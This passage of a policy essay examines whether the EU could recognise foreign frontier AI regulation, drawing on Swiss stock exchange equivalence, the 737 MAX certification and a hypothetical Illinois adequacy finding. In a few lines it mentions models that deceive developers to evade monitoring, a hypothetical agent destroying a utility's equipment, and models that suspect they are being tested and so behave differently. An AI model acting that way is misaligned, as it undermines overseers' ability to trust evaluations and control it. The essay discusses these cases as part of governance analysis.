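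But the Commission has much more discretion over equivalence in financial services than over data adequacy. A country has no right to a finding even if it meets every criterion, and the Commission also considers matters such as sanctions and tax policy. In 2019 it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse because talks on a broader agreement with Switzerland had stalled.

European investment firms had to trade many shares either on venues in the EU or on foreign exchanges that the European Commission had found equivalent. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) examined how Switzerland supervised its stock exchanges, listed shares, informed investors and prevented market abuse. It found the system equivalent but limited the finding to one year. Any extension would depend in particular on progress towards an agreement on Switzerland's participation in the EU's single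 market. The corresponding findings for the United States, Hong Kong and Australia had no time limit, as a commentary on Mondaq points out.

The European Commission's second decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018), repeated the favourable assessment but lasted only until 30 June 2019. The Commission let it expire because the wider agreement had not progressed, according to Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019).

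From 1 July, Switzerland prohibited trading venues in the EU from offering certain Swiss shares, a countermeasure it had prepared in advance (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). Once the shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU's restriction did not apply to them, so European firms could keep buying them in Switzerland. FOW (2019), a trade publication, reported that the main Swiss exchange had increased its share of trading in Swiss stocks, at least in the short term.

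The EU later narrowed its restriction to shares with a European Economic Area identification number, according to Mondaq's *Switzerland again allows dual listings in the EU*, so the restriction no longer applied to Swiss shares. Switzerland lifted its ban on 1 May 2025 but was still seeking equivalence, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025).

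Swiss supervision had not worsened when the EU let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse at the end of June 2019. The Commission had used the decision as leverage in a separate negotiation. Similar discretion over AI would let it act quickly if a foreign regulator lost its expert staff, but also during a tariff dispute. A developer could not tell from its own regulator's performance whether the equivalence finding would last.

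### Aviation before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on mutual recognition agreements rather than one-sided findings, but they too must judge how far to trust foreign oversight. The American FAA certifies Boeing's aircraft, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, must then approve them for Europe. Under an agreement in place since May 2011, EASA became less and less involved in projects that the FAA had approved, according to AIN (2021), an aviation news service.

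For the 737 MAX, EASA concentrated on the main new features it knew about, difficult compliance questions and points where European and American rules differed. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, was new or critical. EASA approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. MCAS could act on false readings from a single sensor, and it contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to DW.

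The FAA had not understood the software either. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did and had only "limited involvement" in overseeing it (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). In effect, EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. Comparing European and American rules would not have revealed the problem, because the authorities lacked information about the aircraft.

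Similarly, if a developer never tested its frontier model for a dangerous ability, it would have nothing to report about it to its home regulator. A foreign authority that looked only at what the regulator passed on would miss the danger too.

After the first 737 MAX crash, EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency instructions the day they were issued. After the second, it suspended the aircraft's flights in Europe on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA acted. EASA could do this because it had recognized American certification without giving up its power to ground aircraft.

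EASA then spent over 20 months on its own review. Among other problems, it found a wiring fault that could have moved the aircraft's stabilizer without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this fault. EASA's conditions for letting the aircraft fly again nearly matched the FAA's. Aviation Today (2021) lists two exceptions. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to stop a false stall warning from distracting them, and it prohibited the use of the autopilot on certain high-precision approaches.

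EASA had worked with Boeing and the FAA on the repairs, and its questions probably influenced the FAA's conditions, so the similar outcome doesn't mean that the second review was largely a waste of time. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had stopped the trend towards less involvement and would make its own safety assessments of American projects.

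### Who could challenge a bad AI finding

In data protection, legal challenges by one person, Max Schrems, led the EU Court of Justice to invalidate two adequacy decisions. It is hard to see who would bring a similar challenge against an AI equivalence finding.

A private person can ask the EU courts directly to annul a decision only if it concerns that person directly and, in many cases, individually. Even Latombe, whose own data goes to the United States, may still lose his appeal on this point. Someone who feared a disaster from a poorly supervised model would be in a weaker position, because everyone else would have the same reason to fear it. In Carvalho, a climate case decided in 2021, the Court of Justice held that families who thought the EU's emissions targets were too weak could not challenge them, because the effects of climate change on their lives did not make the targets of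 individual concern to them.

Schrems could start with a complaint to an independent national authority. The EU has no independent supervisor for frontier models. The AI Office supervises them, but it is part of the Commission, which would presumably also make the equivalence finding. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, but they have a commercial interest in keeping the model available.

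A victim could also sue a developer for damages in a national court. If the developer argued that the finding had excused it from the relevant duty, the judge could ask the Court of Justice whether the finding was valid. But by then somebody would already have suffered harm. The Commission has also dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused an injury. Meyers regrets that decision because it leaves it uncertain who is responsible.

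Member states and the European Parliament can more easily challenge a Commission decision because they do not have to show that it affects them. A European developer might also sue if it had to follow rules from which its foreign rival was exempt. But a government may want its companies to have the foreign model, and the developer would be suing over its own costs, so neither would necessarily sue if foreign supervision became dangerous.

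This would give companies more stability, because a single complaint would be less likely to upset their arrangements overnight, as happened with the Schrems judgments. The Commission's record in finance suggests that it can correct a finding without waiting for a lawsuit, since it repealed five at once in 2019. But those five covered business that the countries themselves did not think worth changing the law for, and the Swiss finding lapsed for reasons unrelated to supervision. Neither case shows the Commission giving up a commercially important finding because foreign oversight had deteriorated, and it appears never to have done so in data protection.

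EASA changed its approach to American oversight only after two crashes. Where the first accident could be a catastrophe, regulators should not wait for one to learn that a finding was wrong. Having no rights-holder to challenge findings would therefore mostly be a loss. Somebody else would need the right to demand a review and to go to court if the Commission refused. For frontier AI, a public body with technical staff and access to the foreign regulator's evidence would be better suited to this role than a private citizen.

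## Applying the adequacy procedure to a foreign frontier AI regime

The Commission has no power to recognize a foreign AI regime, so this case is hypothetical. Suppose the EU added an article modelled on Article 45 of the GDPR to the AI Act, and Illinois asked for an adequacy finding on its frontier AI law, the only one of the three state laws that requires an audit. If the Commission found the law adequate, a developer that complied with it would no longer have to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

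A single American state could be a candidate, because Article 45 lets the Commission assess a territory within a country. A unilateral finding would also suit a state, since the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign governments without Congress's consent. A finding for Illinois could also matter to companies based elsewhere, because any large developer that deploys a frontier model there must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state.

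### The two sets of duties

Officials would begin by comparing the text of the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice with that of the act the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026.

| Duty | EU | Illinois | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^25 operations, and others that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Not equivalent |
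| Safety framework | The Code requires one and says which responsibilities it must assign | The statute requires one from 2028, and the developer must publish and follow it | Equivalent, for models that both laws cover |
| Risk assessment | Covers all systemic risks, including manipulation; full report to the AI Office before release | Covers catastrophic risks; published summary by the time of release | Partly equivalent |
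| Outside audit | Outside testing of the model under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance from 2028 | Neither can replace the other |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not equivalent, because Illinois counts fewer incidents |
| Security of model weights | Adequate protection against theft | The developer describes its own practices and must follow them | Unproven from the text |
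| Regulator | Can test models and keep them off the market; part of the Commission | Receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Not equivalent in powers; no objection on independence |
| Penalties | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Not equivalent |

### A model between the two thresholds

The foreign law's scope alone would rule out an adequacy finding for the whole law. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*. EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk and impose its stricter duties on the developer.

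The same model used less than a third of the computation that would make it a frontier model in Illinois. For this model, the developer doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor there, and doesn't have to report incidents. If the Commission excused everyone who complied with Illinois law, it would excuse this developer without requiring any of these measures for the model.

Quite a few models fall into this gap: about fifteen in Epoch AI's May 2026 count, against three above the higher threshold.

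The Commission could limit its finding to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as it limited its decision on Canada to recipients subject to the federal privacy act. That finding would have no gap in scope, but by Epoch's figures it would cover about one in six of the models that concern the EU.

The EU could also close most of the gap with Illinois by raising its threshold to 10^26. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress requires it, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the figure as under review. The Commission could still designate models below the new threshold one by one, a power Illinois officials don't have.

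### The other verdicts

The safety framework is the best match. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. Illinois asks for "internal governance practices" without naming these roles, but its auditors must assess whether the developer has appointed senior staff to the task and given them enough authority. Essential equivalence allows this difference in form because the substance is close. Illinois can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

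The match is weaker for risk assessment. The Commission could probably rely on an Illinois assessment of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. It would still need a separate assessment of large-scale manipulation, which the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

The Code's outside experts test the model, while an Illinois auditor examines the developer's compliance. The auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test promised in its framework, and would not have to judge whether the tests were good.

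Illinois's reporting rules exclude some serious incidents that the EU's cover, although they appear stricter. Suppose an AI agent destroys the control equipment of a Belgian water utility, causing €40 million of damage but no injuries. The developer would have two days to tell the AI Office, under the deadline for critical infrastructure described in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Illinois would probably receive no report, because the damage is far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. Illinois may go further than the EU on deception by models. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident there even if it has harmed no one, provided that it materially increases catastrophic risk.

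The Commission could not assess the security duty by comparing legal texts alone. Illinois requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model), but sets no minimum level of protection. A developer with poor security could therefore comply by describing it accurately. Large developers might still have good security, so the Commission would have to examine their practices before deciding.

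The regulators' powers differ greatly, and the Illinois act gives state officials none of the EU powers described here. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model, either because the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' actions. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

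Data protection law requires an independent supervisor, but the AI Office lacks that independence because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The Commission would therefore find it hard to justify rejecting Illinois's regime for lack of independence.

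The maximum fine is much larger in the EU than in Illinois. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. Illinois would have to prove 200 such violations to reach the EU maximum.

Based on the texts, the Commission should refuse to recognize the Illinois law as a whole. The law's yearly audit covers only the largest developers' frontier models, so it does not make the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model safer. This weakens the case an advocate for Illinois could make, that the audit is a real strength and that a risk-based test lets strengths compensate for weaknesses.

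### What would count as evidence of practice

Even a narrow adequacy finding on safety frameworks would need proof that developers follow them and that officials notice when they don't, and that proof doesn't exist yet. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, so a careful assessment could hardly finish before 2029.

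The Commission should ask how many people at the Illinois agency can understand a technical risk assessment. It should publish its own figure too, to avoid Peter Ford's old complaint that Europe measures foreign practice but not its own. Days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so if the agency is short of staff, lack of money may not be the reason.

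The developer may redact the audit report before the state sees it, so the Commission would learn more from the unredacted copy, which the developer must keep for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards. An audit that found a serious failing, followed by a lawsuit from the attorney general, would be better evidence that the system works than a year of spotless reports, which would prove little.

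From January 2029, the Illinois agency must publish yearly incident totals without naming developers. A low total could mean that models are safe or that developers aren't reporting incidents. The lack of complaints under Safe Harbor was hard to interpret for the same reason. The AI Office could resolve some of this ambiguity by comparing its records with the agency's. If it had received six reports about a model and Illinois had received one, officials could check whether the other five fell outside the Illinois definition or whether the developer had failed to file them.

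Such comparisons would be harder with most other governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Europe has little experience of its own to use as a benchmark, because its enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

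### Why test results travel badly

Test results are the most direct evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they are hard to reuse in another country. If a laboratory in Chicago reports that a model failed all 50 tasks in a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, an official in Brussels can't tell much from that result.

If the testers used the public version, the model may have failed only because it refused to answer, and someone who stole the weights could train it not to refuse. If they gave it one attempt at each task and no tools, an attacker who used tools and tried repeatedly might do better. Fifty tasks is also a small sample. Even if the tasks were representative, 50 failures would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent.

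*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposed a common evaluation report. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, who they were and what access they had. It would also describe how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which statistics they used, which hazards they covered and what they knew they had missed. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the test met Japan's standard without commissioning another test.

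The proposal is usefully modest because governments would only have to agree on what a report must contain, not on how to test models or how much risk to accept. Christoph argues that testers should keep using different methods, because one method may reveal a danger that another misses. For the Chicago test, the official could immediately see from the report whether the refusals had been switched off.

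It would not show whether the testers were competent or honest. Christoph therefore also wants minimum conditions for outside evaluators, such as those on independence and access, and accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. But Christoph acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce, and a template would not increase their number.

Inconsistent vocabulary is another obstacle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It observes that organisations use the same term for different claims, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. The paper proposes standard types of claim, argument and evidence. These would help an official compare two safety cases, although the types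 can overlap and two honest teams might still classify the same argument differently.

Lee et al. also describe a problem that better documentation can't fix. Engineers can certify an aircraft control system and then leave it alone, but an AI provider may update a model without telling the companies that build on it. The evidence then describes a system that no longer exists. Evaluators also often lack a fixed right answer, so they argue that a system is no worse than whatever people used before. That comparison may not hold in a country where people used something else.

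Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96 per cent of cases in a British government test.

Support for comparable evidence extends beyond Western governments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, call for evaluations that produce comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence. A shared format for evidence might be easier to agree on than shared rules, because adopting it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model has to be.

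Until such a format exists, the Commission would have to rerun important tests or review them in detail with the original testers, so a finding would save much less work than intended.

### Three stress tests from the data record

Suppose the Commission nevertheless adopted a finding on Illinois with the usual features of an adequacy decision: no expiry date, no list of events that would suspend it, and a review every four years. The history of data transfers suggests three ways it could fail.

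Most Safe Harbor members failed even a check of their published policies, and American officials rarely punished them. Illinois would do better because an outsider audits large developers every year. But each developer writes its own framework and has the same reason as a Safe Harbor member to keep its promises vague. An auditor will struggle to find a violation if the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards against biological misuse. An adequacy finding for Illinois would avoid this problem only if the Commission read the frameworks and refused relief to developers whose promises were too vague to audit.

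An ordinary adequacy decision works badly when the foreign regulator loses its independence or a court blocks the law it enforces. The Commission left its decision on the United States in force after *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal. Illinois is less exposed to that event, because its governor can't dismiss the attorney general, but it is exposed to a similar one. If the Trump administration's task force on state AI laws persuaded a federal court to block the Illinois law, developers would no longer have to follow it, but the European finding would still excuse them from the equivalent duties under the AI Act. Private parties in Illinois couldn't step in, because the state law gives them no right to sue.

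FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its most difficult level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If the Commission had adopted an adequacy finding in July 2025 with a four-year review cycle, the first review would not have been due until July 2029.

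The benchmark shows that a model's mathematical ability can go from almost nothing to almost complete in fourteen months, less than a third of a review period. Skill at mathematics is not itself a danger, and other abilities may improve more slowly, but a finding that Illinois developers test for the right dangers could become outdated just as fast. The Code expects developers to update their reports on a model as its risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the finding that excuses them should be updated at least as quickly.

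### Five designs and their costs

Each of these failures has a plausible remedy, and none of the remedies is free.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings for single duties | A foreign law that matches only in parts | A separate assessment for each duty | Developers that want complete relief |
| Sunset dates | Slow reviews | Repeated work for a small staff | Developers, which would find it harder to plan; foreign governments that fear political pressure |
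| Automatic suspension | A regulator that loses its powers or independence | European duties return suddenly, perhaps after a false alarm | The Commission and the foreign government, which both lose discretion |
| Joint inspections | Unchecked promises | Scarce experts, and more people with access to trade secrets | Developers, and probably the US government |
| Approved company commitments | Gaps in the foreign law | Long approvals | Small developers, and campaigners who distrust private negotiations |

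The state clauses already provide a precedent for findings on single duties, and two of them cover only incident reporting. Such findings suit Illinois well because its law matches the European one on only some duties. However, developers would still deal with both regulators. Duties also depend on one another, so splitting them between two governments could leave each with incomplete information. For example, an incident report is more useful to an official who has read the developer's risk assessment.

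A sunset date would force the Commission to reassess a foreign regime, as one did with Britain's in 2025. For frontier AI, one year would be a reasonable period. The Commission might use each renewal as a bargaining chip, as it did with the Swiss stock exchanges. The law could reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusing renewal and limiting them to the quality of AI oversight, but it could do little about the workload. If five jurisdictions had findings, a unit of about 36 people would face a renewal every ten weeks or so on top of its own investigations.

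Automatic suspension works only if the triggers are facts that outsiders can verify. A court blocking the law, or the Illinois agency missing the deadline for its yearly report, would be a better trigger than "the regulator is no longer independent", which people will argue about for months. Some triggers could apply to a single company. Illinois developers must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it, and a developer that failed to do so could lose its exemption while the others kept theirs.

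A false alarm would still be expensive for developers, so the rule could give them 60 days to resume most of their European duties. Incident reporting should resume at once, because emailing the AI Office takes little effort and the Office needs to hear about incidents in the first weeks after a regulator stops working.

Joint inspections would guard against the failure behind the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which neither authority understood the product. The Illinois agency has no power under the act to test a model, so the inspection would have to use the Commission's powers, with Illinois officials attending by agreement. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous year. This rule is sensible, but it may exclude many of the experts in a small field.

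Developers would object to showing their most valuable secrets to more people. The US government might object as well. A directive like the one it issued on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could keep European inspectors out of a laboratory even if both the developer and Illinois had invited them.

The last design, modeled on binding corporate rules, would have the EU assess a developer rather than a foreign government. The developer could submit one safety framework for its worldwide operations to the AI Office for approval and accept legal responsibility for it through a company in the EU. The AI Act already provides some of the powers this would require. The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding by decision, and under the July 2026 regulation it can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them.

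This is the only one of the five designs that helps with the 3 × 10^25 model, because the commitments would apply to whatever models the company agreed to include. It would also work for a developer in a country with no AI law. But approval could be as slow as it is for binding corporate rules, and the developer might have replaced the models described in its framework by then. The AI Office would do better to approve the developer's procedures, such as who can stop a release and what evidence that person must see, and leave the details of each model to later reports. Small developers would still find the process expensive. Like a data exporter's contract, the commitments couldn't bind the government of the country where the company works, and that government might forbid the company to give the AI Office the access it had promised.

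For Illinois, the Commission could combine several of these designs in a narrow decision. From 2029, it could accept a framework that complied with Illinois law in place of a European one for models above 10^26 operations, if the developer sent the AI Office its unredacted audit report. The decision would expire after a year and would be suspended immediately if a court blocked the Illinois law. Developers would still have to give the AI Office incident reports, assessments of the risks that Illinois law does not cover, and access to the model for testing.

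This decision would be defensible, but it would save developers very little. The two frameworks are similar enough that a competent legal team can probably already write one document that satisfies both laws. The Commission has the least reason to rely on Illinois for the duties that are most expensive to perform twice, above all testing.
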